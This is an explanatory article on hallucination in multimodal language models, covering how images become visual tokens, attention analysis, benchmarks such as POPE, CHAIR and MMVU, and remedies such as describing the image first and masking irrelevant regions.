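# Describing the image first and masking irrelevant regions as remedies for hallucination in multimodal language models

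## What is hallucination in a model that reads images?

A multimodal large language model (MLLM), also known as a vision-language model, is a language model that accepts images as well as text. People use them to caption photographs, read documents and charts, and answer questions about medical scans. Sometimes the output contradicts the image or describes something the image does not show, which researchers call hallucination.

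A model can make some of these errors even though it describes the same image correctly when asked plainly. *Unveiling the Ignorance of MLLMs* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2024) studies such cases with pairs of plain and misleading questions, and proposes two remedies. Content-guided refinement (CGR) prompts the model to describe the image before answering. Visual attention refinement (VAR) plays down the parts of the image that are irrelevant to the question. Both are inference-time methods, which change the model's input but not its weights (the numbers it learned in training). The same team also changed the weights by training models further on 112,000 question pairs.

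### From a photograph to an answer

A model might be given a photograph of a woman talking on a cell phone, with no bench in it, and asked, "Is there a bench in the image?" Most MLLMs consist of a visual encoder, a connector and a language model, which process the photograph in that order.

LLaVA-1.5, an open model used in many hallucination studies, takes in a photograph as a square of 336 by 336 pixels. Its visual encoder cuts the square into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) had shown that a network can classify images very well when it treats them as sequences of patches, much as a language model treats a sentence as a sequence of words. *Beyond Token Stacking* (2026) gives the number of patches as N = HW/P², the area of the image divided by the area of a patch. For LLaVA-1.5, this gives a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches,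 the same number that *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) reports.

The encoder turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then combines information across patches, so that the vector for a patch of pavement also carries something about the scene around it. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on these models, describes the resulting vectors as capturing both local details and global structure. This matters for masking because the vector for one patch also contains some information about other patches.

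Next the connector converts the vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. In the original LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the connector was a single trained matrix; LLaVA-1.5 uses a small two-layer network instead. The converted vectors are called visual tokens. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in Qwen2.5-VL, another open model, they go into the language model's context "like the embedding of any other token". The language model therefore receives one long row of vectors: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the visual tokens and the words of the question. It has no other access to the picture. Some older designs, such as Flamingo, feed the image in through extra layers instead, but the single row is still in use, for example in the model built on Qwen3.5 that the *Xiaomi-Lens-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes.

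The number of visual tokens per image varies widely between models. LLaVA-NeXT can use up to 2,880, while Gemma 3 uses 256. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and then averages them down to 256 tokens. Each token then covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels, which is large enough to hold a line of small print.

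The language model now produces its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image and everything written so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer:

$$P(\text{answer}) = P(w_1 \mid V) \times P(w_2 \mid V, w_1) \times P(w_3 \mid V, w_1, w_2) \times \cdots$$

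Here *V* stands for the visual tokens and each *w* for a token of the answer. The model picks a token, appends it and repeats. It answers the bench question in a single step, and it has hallucinated a bench if "Yes" scores higher than "No". In a longer caption, an early error becomes part of the input for every later word. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, found hallucinated objects more often late in a caption than early. They suggest that models may infer further objects from the ones already named.

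### Attention, layers and heads

The language model moves information from the visual tokens to the words through a mechanism called attention. For each token, the model computes three vectors called a query, a key and a value. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives a score, which determines how much of the second token's value flows into the first.

Suppose the image had only three patches, and take the question word "bench" with the query (2, 1).

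| Patch | Key | Score | Exponential of score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground behind the woman | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| Her coat | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| Sky | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The weights are the exponentials divided by their total, 11.11, so they add up to 1. The model mixes the three patches' values in these proportions and adds the result to the vector for "bench", which now carries information mostly about the ground behind the woman.

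Real models scale the scores before this step. More importantly, a word's attention is divided among all the tokens before it, including text. *CausalLens*, a 2026 paper on reducing hallucination, reports that the system prompt alone can take more than 60% of the total. In that case, the 0.67 in the table would shrink to at most 0.27.

A model runs many such calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own learned way of producing queries, keys and values. If a second head gave the three patches weights of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, the average over both heads would be 0.38, 0.24 and 0.38. Each head puts most of its weight on one patch, but the average gives the first and third patches equal weight.

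Each layer contains several heads, and the vectors pass through the layers in order. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists 32 layers for the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5 and 64 for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. Placing the visual tokens' weights back on the grid of patches gives an attention map, which shows how much weight each part of the image received. There is a separate map for each combination of layer, head and word, so anyone using an attention map has to choose one. A large weight means only that a patch contributed heavily to the mix. That contribution may have been wrong, or later layers may have outweighed it.

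### Kinds of hallucination

*OmniHallu* (2026) defines a hallucinated output as one with any claim that the input contradicts or does not support. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) also includes contradictions of established world knowledge, such as a model mistaking the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids. CGR and VAR target hallucination in the narrower sense, since neither gives the model facts it lacks.

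Five kinds of error come up again and again:

| Kind | What the image shows | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A woman on the phone, no bench | She is sitting on a bench |
| Attribute | A blue dress | The dress is red |
| Relation | A cup to the left of a plate | The cup is to the right of the plate |
| Count | One car | There are two cars |
| Text | A sign reading "Exit 12" | The sign reads "Exit 17" |

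Researchers do not agree on how to classify hallucinations. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), the source of the dress and car examples, treats a wrong count as an attribute error. Chen, Min and colleagues classify it as an object error. *HalluScope* (2026) has 12 categories and separates a wrong count of one thing from a wrong comparison between several. The rates of "attribute hallucination" reported in two papers may therefore cover different mistakes.

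### How researchers score the errors

The simplest test is to ask a model whether a particular object is in the picture. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced POPE, a benchmark made of such yes/no questions. It has six questions for each of 500 images from MSCOCO, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs. Half the questions are about objects in the picture and half are about absent ones. Li, Du and colleagues chose the absent objects in three ways: at random, from the most common objects in the collection, or from the objects that most often appear together with what is in the picture. The last version, called adversarial, is the hardest. InstructBLIP, the best model in their test, fell from 88.7% accuracy on the random version to 74.4% on the adversarial one.

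POPE results often come as an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of objects present that get a "yes"). F1 can make a bad model look better than it is. In the 2023 test, MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to almost every question and got an F1 of 66.7, even though its accuracy was 50%, the same as flipping a coin.

Captions need a different measure. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, proposed CHAIR, which compares the objects in a caption with the objects that people have marked in the image:

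$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{sentences with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

In the CHAIR paper's example, a captioning system wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench". One of the three objects it names is false, so CHAIR_i, the share of named objects that are false, is 0.33. CHAIR_s, the share of sentences that contain a false object, is 1 because the caption's only sentence has one. A lower score on either measure means less hallucination.

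CHAIR is still widely used despite well-known weaknesses. It covers only 80 types of object and ignores colours, counts and positions. It also doesn't penalise omissions, so a model can improve its score by writing less. Li and colleagues found that LLaVA's CHAIR_i rose from 10.5% to 18.8% when they asked for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", which also produced longer captions. Matching words to objects sometimes fails as well. Chen, Yang and colleagues had to filter out "orange" because the procedure kept counting it as the fruit when it referred to the colour.

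For questions with short written answers, such as the date on a receipt, researchers use exact match and token F1. Exact match gives 1 if the answer is identical to the correct one and 0 otherwise. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words:

$$\text{F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{words in common}}{\text{words in the answer} + \text{words in the correct answer}}$$

If the receipt says "14 March 2019" and the model answers "14 March 2018", exact match is 0 and token F1 is 4/6, or 0.67. The answer is plainly wrong, and token F1 still gives it two thirds of the marks. (This F1 counts words and has a different meaning from the one in POPE.)

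The last measure, AUROC, scores how well an attention map ranks patches inside the evidence region above patches outside it. The evidence region is the part of the image that people marked as needed to answer the question. Across all pairs of one inside patch and one outside patch, AUROC is the share in which the inside patch has the higher weight, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. In the three-patch example, if the evidence is the ground behind the woman, the AUROC is 100 because that patch has a higher weight than both others. If the evidence is the coat, the AUROC is 50 because the coat has a higher weight than only one of the other two patches. Random weights also give 50 on average, so a map that scores 55 is only slightly better than chance.

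A high AUROC can be misleading too. Researchers also use it to evaluate detectors that rank the words of a caption by how likely they are to be hallucinated. Chen, Yang and colleagues tried a detector that used only a word's position in the caption. It averaged 79.7 across six models, while the best of the seven serious methods they tested averaged 81.3.

### Failing to perceive and failing to use

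None of these scores shows why an answer was wrong. The encoder may have lost the detail, which can happen when one token represents a whole line of small print. Or the visual tokens may contain the right information, but the language model's answer does not depend on it. The difference matters for the remedies, because a description or a mask is unlikely to recover detail the encoder never captured.

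In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues tried to distinguish errors that come from misreading the image from errors that come from habits of language. They trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone, then checked which model shared the captioning system's mistakes. For a plate of food, one system had written "broccoli and a fork", though the image contained no fork. The image model predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while the word model's first choice was "fork". Among the systems they tested, those that hallucinated more tended to make language-based errors like this one.

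More recent work looks inside the MLLM. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports that models miscount when images contradict common knowledge, such as pictures of animals with three legs. Yet the attention maps of Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell on the right details, and a simple classifier could read the correct information from the visual encoder's output. The classifier result is better evidence, because a high attention weight proves little by itself. Together, the two results suggest that the information was present but memorised knowledge overrode it.

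Not every paper separates perception from reasoning in this way. *MM-THEBench* (2026) counts ignoring visible evidence as a failure of perception, alongside misidentifying objects, and reserves "reasoning" for bad deductions made afterwards. Liu, Liang and colleagues avoided the problem of definition in practice by first asking the model a plain question about the image and taking a correct answer as a sign that it had understood what was there.

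## Why would a model that has seen the image answer wrongly?

Liu, Liang and colleagues give two reasons. Most questions in MLLMs' training data have a true premise, so the models get little practice at rejecting false premises. The models also give little attention to the image when they answer. The team designed CGR and VAR to correct the second problem, so it matters whether low attention causes the errors.

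### The MMVU benchmark

The evidence comes from MMVU (MLLM Misresponses despite Visual Understanding), a benchmark of 893 hand-written question pairs. Both questions in a pair are about the same image. The positive question asks plainly about something in it, while the negative question contains a false or distracting premise. Each question has four options, one of them correct.

The pairs cover 12 categories. One is about text and numbers in the image, and six are about properties of things: presence, colour or texture, number, shape, posture and position. The other five need some wider understanding: abstract knowledge such as emotions and symbols, concrete knowledge such as landmarks and celebrities, specialist expertise, activities, and relationships. To write a negative question, the team usually changed whatever the category is about, for example by swapping a digit or giving a wrong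 count.

One example from Liu, Liang and colleagues uses a picture of a dog and a small cat on a blanket:

| | Positive question | Negative question |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How many puppies are there in the picture? | Does the picture show a dog and its pups? |
| Right option | One puppy, and the other animal is a cat | A dog, and the smaller animal is a cat |
| A wrong option | Two puppies | A dog and its two puppies |

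A model that gets the first question right has apparently told the cat from a puppy. If it answers the second question with "a dog and its two puppies", it has gone along with the false premise anyway. (The wording is a little untidy, since the same animal is a puppy in one right answer and a dog in the other.)

The benchmark has two scores. Robustness accuracy (RA) is the share of all pairs in which both answers are right. The misleading rate (MR) covers only the pairs whose positive question the model answered correctly, and is the share of those in which the negative answer is wrong:

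$$\text{RA} = \frac{\text{pairs with both right}}{\text{all pairs}} \qquad \text{MR} = \frac{\text{pairs with positive right, negative wrong}}{\text{pairs with positive right}}$$

A model's RA falls whether it recognises the cat but is then misled into calling it a puppy, or takes both animals for puppies from the start. Only the first error raises its MR, because MR excludes the pair in the second case.

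The team tested 15 models in 2024, all of them long out of date. These are six of them:

| Model | RA (%) | MR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B | 66.74 | 18.47 |
| GPT-4o | 65.06 | 19.53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.32 | 22.69 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 47.14 | 34.22 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 39.53 | 35.11 |
| VILA1.5 13B | 25.76 | 62.30 |

LLaVA-1.6 7B matters most here, because the team used it both to study attention and to test the remedies. Its percentages correspond to 640 pairs in which it answered the positive question correctly, and in 219 of those it got the negative question wrong. In another 253 pairs it failed the positive question. So fewer than half of the 472 pairs it didn't get fully right fit the description of a model that understood the image and answered wrongly anyway. The proportion for GPT-4o is about the same, 141 out of 312.

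Some of the 219 pairs in which the model was supposedly misled probably reflect lucky guesses too. With four options, a model that guessed blindly whenever it couldn't read the image would be right once for every three times it was wrong. At that rate, LLaVA-1.6, with 253 wrong answers, would also have guessed correctly about 84 times. It would then have answered the negative question wrongly in about 63 of those cases, which is more than a quarter of the 219.

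Guessing also affects how to read the low scores. Liu, Liang and colleagues list random performance as an RA of 25% and an MR of 50%. But a model guessing both answers independently would get both right in only one of 16 pairs, for an RA of 6.25% and an MR of 75%. VILA1.5 looks no better than random against the published figures, but its RA is about four times what independent guessing would give.

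The same correction applies to a control experiment in which the team removed the images from a subset of 300 pairs. Three models' scores fell from between 52% and 61% to between 10% and 17%. The team describes this as worse than random, but it is somewhat better. The models can get a few answers from the wording alone, but they need the image for most of them.

### Training on questions with true premises

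The first explanation is that existing training sets consist mostly of positive questions, so a model learns that whatever a question mentions is usually in the image. To test this, Liu, Liang and colleagues trained a small model on different mixtures of generated questions and measured its RA on the 300-pair subset. They tried two formats, one with direct answers such as "yes" and "no" and one with four options.

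| Training questions | RA with direct answers (%) | RA with four options (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive only | 30.33 | 27.33 |
| Negative only | 0.00 | 26.00 |
| Both | 27.67 | 43.33 |

This is better evidence than a correlation, because the team changed the training data and the errors changed with it. But adding negative questions helped only in the four-option format, which is also the format of MMVU. With direct answers, it made the model slightly worse. The combined sets were also about twice as large as the others. The experiment supports the idea that training data matters, but it doesn't show that a shortage of negative questions caused the errors in the models people use.

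### How the team measured attention

For the second explanation, Liu, Liang and colleagues examined the 7B and 34B versions of LLaVA-1.6. They averaged the final layer's attention weights over all heads to get a single grid *A*, in which the cell in row *i* and column *j* is the attention from token *i* to token *j*.

They kept the rows for the answer tokens and divided the columns into three blocks: the system prompt, the image and the question. Within each block, they took the largest weight in every row and then averaged these maxima over the answer tokens:

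$$\text{score}(\text{block}) = \underset{i \,\in\, \text{answer}}{\text{mean}} \; \max_{j \,\in\, \text{block}} A_{ij}$$

The system prompt scored highest, the question second, and the image last. The team took this as a sign that the models may underuse visual information.

Measuring attention by the largest weight understates the image's share, because attention to the image is spread over many tokens. Suppose an answer token gives 30% of its attention to an image of 576 tokens, spread evenly, and 10% to a single token of the system prompt. The image receives three times as much attention in total, but its largest weight is only 0.0005. The system prompt's is 0.1, nearly 200 times as large.

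High scores for the system prompt are also unsurprising, because language models tend to put a lot of weight on a few tokens that carry little meaning, such as the marker at the very start of the input. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. We can infer little about how the model reached its answer from a large weight on a sink.

The team then compared positive and negative questions. This time they used the rows for the question tokens, again took the largest weight in each row, and kept the smallest of those maxima. This score, which is the attention to the image from the question word that attends to it least, was lower for negative questions than for positive ones. However, the score depends on a single word, and the two questions in a pair contain different words. If the negative question is longer, it also has more chances to contain a word with a very low weight.

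Confidence fell as well. The team converted the model's raw scores for the four options into probabilities and compared the probability of the right option in the two versions of the question:

$$\text{confidence ratio} = \frac{P_{\text{neg}}}{P_{\text{pos}}}$$

If the model gives the right option a probability of 70% on the positive question and 28% on the negative one, the ratio is 0.4. But the team computed this ratio for pairs in which the model got the positive question right and the negative one wrong. The right option must have been the model's first choice on the positive question but not on the negative one, so its probability was almost certain to fall.

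The team suggests that weak attention to the image leads to poor answers. It found that attention and confidence are both lower on negative questions, but a confusing question could lower both without either causing the other. Testing whether attention is the cause would require changing it while keeping the question the same.

### Wrong answers with attention in the right place

A final-layer average also leaves out the earlier layers. Liu, Chen and colleagues measured attention in every layer, mainly in LLaVA-1.5 7B, by dividing the average attention an image token receives by the average over all input tokens. Image tokens received less attention than text tokens in every layer, which agrees with the earlier finding. But the early layers concentrated on the question, and the image's share grew in the deeper layers.

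The location of the attention also changed across layers. The first layer spread it almost evenly over the image. Layers 6 to 11 gave the image little attention and showed no clear pattern. In layers 16 to 26, the attention gathered on a few small areas, which tended to match the evidence region.

The researchers then compared right and wrong answers and found that, in both groups, the model's deeper layers paid more attention to the evidence region than to the rest of the image. They call it "seeing but not believing" when the model attends to the evidence but still answers wrongly. In one of their examples, the model attends to the right part of the picture but connects the brand name "Logitech" with a "nano receiver" that isn't there, probably because the two often appear together in its training text.

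This is a problem for the simple version of the diagnosis, in which the model answers wrongly because it hasn't looked at the relevant place. It doesn't prove that the model read that place correctly, though. (How accurately attention maps find the evidence varies a good deal between models and layers.)

Liu, Chen and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the gap. The language model is much larger than the visual encoder, so patterns learned from text may dominate. Alternatively, the problem may resemble one in text-only models, which sometimes ignore facts in a document they are given, especially when it contains a lot of irrelevant material. Both ideas come from earlier research, and the team's attention measurements can't distinguish between them.

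Studies of captions disagree about whether hallucinated words come with less attention to the image than true words. *Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization* (2025) reports that they did in every layer of two older models, Shikra and MiniGPT-4, using 500 images. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) reports about the same amount for both kinds of word in layers 20 to 27, where attention to the image was dominant, and concludes that a lack of attention doesn't cause object hallucination. *When Looking Is Not Enough* (2026) also questions whether low attention is a reliable sign of hallucination.

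*Mitigating Object Hallucinations in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification* (2026) identifies attention heads whose removal makes hallucinated words much less likely, and finds that these heads favour text over the image more strongly than other heads do. The removal shows that these heads contribute to hallucination, but not that they do so because they favour text.

### Where the visual information goes

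A more basic objection to using final-layer attention is that the model may no longer need to attend to the visual tokens by that point, because other tokens already contain the information it needs from them.

In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) tested this with a method called attention knockout. In a chosen group of layers, they set the attention scores between two sets of tokens to minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the attention weights become zero and no information passes directly between the two sets. They then measured the relative drop in the probability of the right answer, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.32 counts as 60%.

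They blocked about nine layers at a time, using six types of question with one-word or one-phrase answers. In LLaVA-1.5 13B, which has 40 layers, they found the following:

| Blocked connection | Effect on the probability of the right answer |
|---|---|
| Question reading the image, first few layers | Falls by about 60% on average |
| Question reading the image, around layer 10 | Falls by about 21% on average in four of the six question types |
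| Answer position reading the question, middle layers | Falls by up to about 30% |
| Answer position reading the image directly | Almost no change in most question types |

Information from the image therefore passes into the words of the question early on, and later from those words to the answer position. In the first few layers, most of it comes from the wider scene, and around layer 10 it comes mainly from the objects that the question mentions. The other models in the study behaved similarly, including LLaVA-1.6 7B, which Liu, Liang and colleagues also examined.

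Zhang and colleagues used only questions that the models had answered correctly. So it is normal for an answer token to pay little direct attention to the image, even when the answer is right, and this doesn't by itself show that the model neglected the image. Attention from the question to the image is more relevant, since that is the route the information takes. But Liu, Liang and colleagues measured this attention in the final layer, long after most of the transfer had taken place.

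Longer answers may depend more on direct access to the image. *What's in the Image?* (2024) blocked a model's generated words from attending to the image, and the model still recovered some of the image's content through the words of the prompt, with an F1 of 0.4. When the prompt's words were blocked instead, the model failed completely.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention Distribution to Information Flow for Hallucination Mitigation*, studied captions with a calculation called attention rollout. It treats each layer's output as half the old vector and half the mixture produced by attention:

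$$F^{\,l} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(I + W)\,F^{\,l-1}$$

Here *W* is the matrix of attention weights, *I* is the identity matrix (which leaves every vector unchanged), and *F* records how much each original token has contributed to each position. If a fifth of a word's attention weight is on the image, a tenth of its content comes from the image in the first layer, and more in later layers. By the final layers of LLaVA-1.5, over 80% of the contribution from the visual tokens had moved to text positions.

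That figure is based on the weights, so it doesn't show whether the information was useful. A second test is more convincing. Zhao and colleagues hid all the visual tokens from a given layer onwards and compared the model's next-word probabilities with the normal ones. The probabilities changed a lot when the hiding started at an early layer, but very little when it started at a late one. They tested this at a single point in a caption, just after the words "The image depicts".

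Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They divided the information that predicts the answer into four parts: what the image and question tokens share, what only the image tokens carry, what only the question tokens carry, and what requires both together. In LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6, the part found only in the image tokens shrank with depth. By the last layer, about 80% of the predictive information was in the question tokens alone. That figure includes whatever information had moved into those tokens from the image, so it doesn't mean that 80% of the answer comes from language.

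I would not lean on the exact percentage, were it the only evidence.

The estimates can't be literal amounts of information, because the answer to a yes/no question carries at most one bit, yet the estimates for the four parts add up to 13.6 bits for that question type. The overall pattern agrees with the knockout and masking experiments, which don't have this problem.

### Changing the attention directly

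In *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of test that the original diagnosis lacks. They kept the questions the same and moved attention from one part of the input to another in the last eight of LLaVA-1.5 7B's 32 layers. They studied the model's tendency to answer "yes" regardless of the question, which is closely related to accepting a false premise.

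On HallusionBench, a set of difficult yes/no questions, "yes" is the right answer 42% of the time. The results were:

| Attention moved | Accuracy (%) | "Yes" answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6 | 89.8 |
| From the question to the image | 47.2 | 83.4 |
| From the system prompt to the image | 51.5 | 65.8 |
| From the system prompt to the question | 58.0 | 39.1 |

Increasing attention to the image helped, which gives the original diagnosis some support, but increasing attention to the question helped more. Removing attention from the system prompt without giving it to anything else made almost no difference. Chan and colleagues conclude that the system prompt takes up attention that both the image and the question need.

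Part of the improvement comes from answering "yes" less often. Random guessing with the same shares of "yes" would have improved from 44% to 52%. The model gained about 12 points, compared with eight for guessing, so some of its gain seems to reflect better use of the input.

The effect also depends on the task. On MME, a benchmark with many questions about things like landmarks and artworks, moving attention from the system prompt to the question cut accuracy from 79% to 61%, and moving it to the image cut it to 66%. The main experiments cover only LLaVA models and yes/no answers, so they don't show whether the effect is the same on MMVU's four-option questions.

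### When memory overrides the image

If the visual information usually reaches the language model, errors may arise when something else outweighs it. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) studied this in ten models using edited pictures, such as one of a blue banana. A model that answers "yellow" either failed to detect the blue or detected it but relied more on what it had learned about ordinary bananas.

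They compared each model's internal vectors for the blue banana with those for a yellow one. A large difference means that the colour has registered. The difference was about as large when the model answered wrongly as when it answered correctly, with ratios between 0.81 and 1.20 across the ten models. Simple classifiers could also read the colour from early layers about equally well in both cases. How strongly a model had registered the colour barely predicted its answer, with an AUROC of 52.8 where chance is 50.

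The final-layer gap between the scores for "blue" and "yellow" was a much better predictor of how often a model succeeded. This is to be expected, because the researchers counted a success whenever "blue" had the higher score in that layer.

They also ran a causal test. When the model was partway through processing the blue banana, they replaced its internal vectors with those from the yellow one. In the nine models they tested, this changed the answer from "blue" to "yellow" in 60% to 84% of cases. Replacing only the vectors at the image positions produced most of this effect, while replacing only those at the text positions produced almost none.

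This seems to conflict with the idea that the question's words have already absorbed the important information by the middle layers. For colour, at least, the image positions still mattered at the layer where Nooralahzadeh and colleagues intervened. That layer comes before the final one, so the result doesn't justify using final-layer attention. The swap shows what determines a correct answer, but this doesn't fully explain why wrong answers happen. When they tried to correct the errors by adjusting the internal vectors of three models, accuracy rose by at most 3.8 points.

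*Seeing is not Enough* (2026) draws the same distinction without relying on attention. It calls missing the evidence a perceptual failure and not using it a process failure. If a model extracted "one dog, one cat" from the picture of the dog and cat and then answered "two puppies", that would be a process failure.

*MM-OPD* (2026) examines the reasoning that models write before they answer, which includes some of the evidence they extract from the image. A model could state the right visual facts and still not use them, because the same reasoning could also contain distracting evidence. Having a model write down what it sees, as CGR does, therefore does not guarantee the right answer, even if it states the right facts.

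## How does describing the image first work?

CGR replaces a single call to the model with two. In the first call, the model receives the image and a fixed request to extract information from it under six headings:

| Heading | What the model should write down |
|---|---|
| Text and numbers | Content, font and precise position |
| Objects | Name, colour, texture, shape, pose, location and quantity |
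| People | Position, gender, facial expression, and whether they are real or only pictured, as on a poster |
| Relationships and interactions | How objects and people relate to each other, in space or otherwise |
| Activities | Anything that people or objects are doing |
| Events | Any significant event or scene |

The model first describes the image without being given the question. In a second call, it receives the question and answers it using both the image and its own description.

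For the picture of the dog and the small cat, the model listed a white and brown dog with smooth fur and a white and gray cat with pointed ears, both sitting on a blanket. With that text in its input, the model can reject "A dog and its two puppies" without having to identify the animals again. However, it should also have described how the animals relate to each other, and instead wrote that the picture was "likely a portrait or poster".

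The headings cover most of MMVU's categories, but not symbols, landmarks or specialist knowledge. On questions about these, a description can help only by recording the visual details that the knowledge applies to.

### Writing the steps down

Liu, Liang and colleagues also tested a prompt they call "Instruction", which they added to the system prompt. It first lists things for the model to extract, much like CGR's headings. The model should then review the image and the question carefully, with the help of two sample answers, one of which corrects a false premise about the colour of a car. Both steps are labelled "DO NOT OUTPUT". Finally, the model should answer with the letter of an option.

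A person could follow these steps silently, but it is less clear that a model can. If it has to reply with a letter straight away, it makes only one pass through its layers first. Anything it extracts exists only in its internal vectors, so the answer has no written list to draw on. The prompt also lengthens the system prompt, which already takes up a lot of attention.

The Instruction prompt lowered the model's robustness accuracy, while CGR raised it slightly. This fits the idea that the model has to write the facts down. But the two prompts also differ in their sample answers, their place in the input and whether the model can see the question while extracting facts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing them down.

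### Why a description might help

Describing the image first may help because the model writes the description before it sees the question, so a false premise in the question can't influence the description. The design ensures this, but whether it improves the answers is conjecture, because the experiments didn't include a version of CGR in which the model sees the question while describing the image. The protection is also incomplete, since the second call still includes the misleading question.

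The description may also help because it turns visual facts into text, which models tend to attend to more than images. This explanation is untested too, because Liu, Liang and colleagues didn't measure attention while using CGR. They describe CGR as a way to increase the model's focus on visual content, but a model that can read the answer in its own description might attend to the image less.

The order of the input could matter because each token draws only on earlier ones. If the description comes after the image and before the question, its tokens can draw on the image, and the question's tokens can draw on both. Blocking attention from the question to the description, as Zhang and colleagues did for the question and the image, would show how much the answer depends on the question's tokens drawing on the description.

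Some indirect evidence suggests that models use visual facts better in written form. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Description Grounding Reduces Hallucinations and Boosts Reasoning in LVLMs*, had GPT-4 rewrite questions about images so that a model could answer them from the text alone. Models answered the rewritten questions more accurately than the original questions with the images. However, GPT-4 had supplied the facts in the rewritten questions, whereas with CGR the model has to supply them itself.

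Finally, describing the image first gives the model more computation before it answers. Answering with one letter takes a single pass through the layers, while a 200-token description adds 200 passes, and each can use the results of the ones before it.

Mitra, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Large Multimodal Models*, provide a partial test of this explanation. In their method, the model lists the relevant objects, their attributes and their relationships before it answers. They compared this with the prompt "Let's think step by step", which gives the model room to write but doesn't tell it to describe anything. These are the results on the image questions in SEED-Bench, a general multiple-choice test:

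| Model | Direct answer (%) | Step by step (%) | Objects and relationships first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP 13B | 48.2 | 37.6 | 56.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 68.2 | 66.7 | 69.7 |
| Sphinx | 71.6 | 70.3 | 74.2 |
| GPT-4V | 69.1 | 72.5 | 74.0 |

Thinking step by step made three of the four models worse, so extra writing isn't enough by itself to improve answers on this test. But step-by-step thinking helped all four on Winoground, where a model has to match two images with two captions that use almost the same words in a different order.

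Longer descriptions didn't help either. On seven of SEED-Bench's categories, LLaVA-1.5 13B scored 72.1% with descriptions of 256 tokens and 71.5% with 1,024. A stricter control would have the model write the same amount about something unrelated to the image.

### The plant in the bathroom

The supplement to the CGR paper pairs a description of a bathroom with a positive question: "What is the object under a plate of yellow plants in the picture?" The options are a towel, a shower enclosure, a sink and a "closestool" (toilet). The answer key lists the toilet as correct.

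However, the model described "A yellow plant in a pot on the counter", and the counter isn't one of the options. A model that relied on this description would probably choose the sink, since bathroom sinks are often set into counters, but the image might still lead it to choose the toilet. The example doesn't include the model's final answer.

The description may even be true. If the counter extends over the back of the toilet, the plant could be both on the counter and above the toilet. But the description would still make the model less likely to choose the right option.

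Under the heading for relationships, the model wrote only that there were various relationships "as described above". That heading should have helped, because the question is about how two objects are placed. But the model had listed ten objects, which make 45 possible pairs, and without the question it had no basis for singling out the plant and the toilet.

CGR therefore depends heavily on the description from its first call. The second call includes the image, so the model has a chance to notice a mistake in the description. But if models favour text over images, as the paper's diagnosis implies, they will tend to follow the description when the two conflict. This preference for text is supposed to make a correct description useful, but it would also make a wrong one more harmful.

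### Closely related methods

The model can instead see the question before it describes the image. Mitra and colleagues did this with their lists of objects and relationships. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also did this in *VCGD*, but had a separate captioning model write the description. Ghosh and colleagues kept the description general, as in CGR, but used it to change how the model chooses each word of its answer.

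| Method | Who writes the description | Question in view while describing | Image in view while answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGR | The answering model | No | Yes |
| Scene-graph prompting (Mitra and colleagues) | The answering model | Yes | Yes |
| Visual description grounding (Ghosh and colleagues) | The answering model | No | Yes |
| Caption-model guidance (Chen, Zhang and colleagues) | A separate model | Yes | Only in one of two parallel calculations |

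### Scene-graph prompting

A scene graph lists the objects in an image, their attributes and the relationships between them. Mitra and colleagues have the model write one in JSON, a standard format for structured data. The model then receives the image, the graph and the question, in that order, with an instruction to use the image and graph as context.

The first call includes the question because a graph of everything in the image could contain a lot of irrelevant material. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025) uses the same method but also includes the answer options in that call.

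Reading the question before writing the graph would probably help with the bathroom image, because the question would prompt the model to record what is under the plant. It could do harm with the image of the dog and the cat. The question "Does the picture show a dog and its pups?" might lead the model to label the cat as a puppy and then base its answer on that label.

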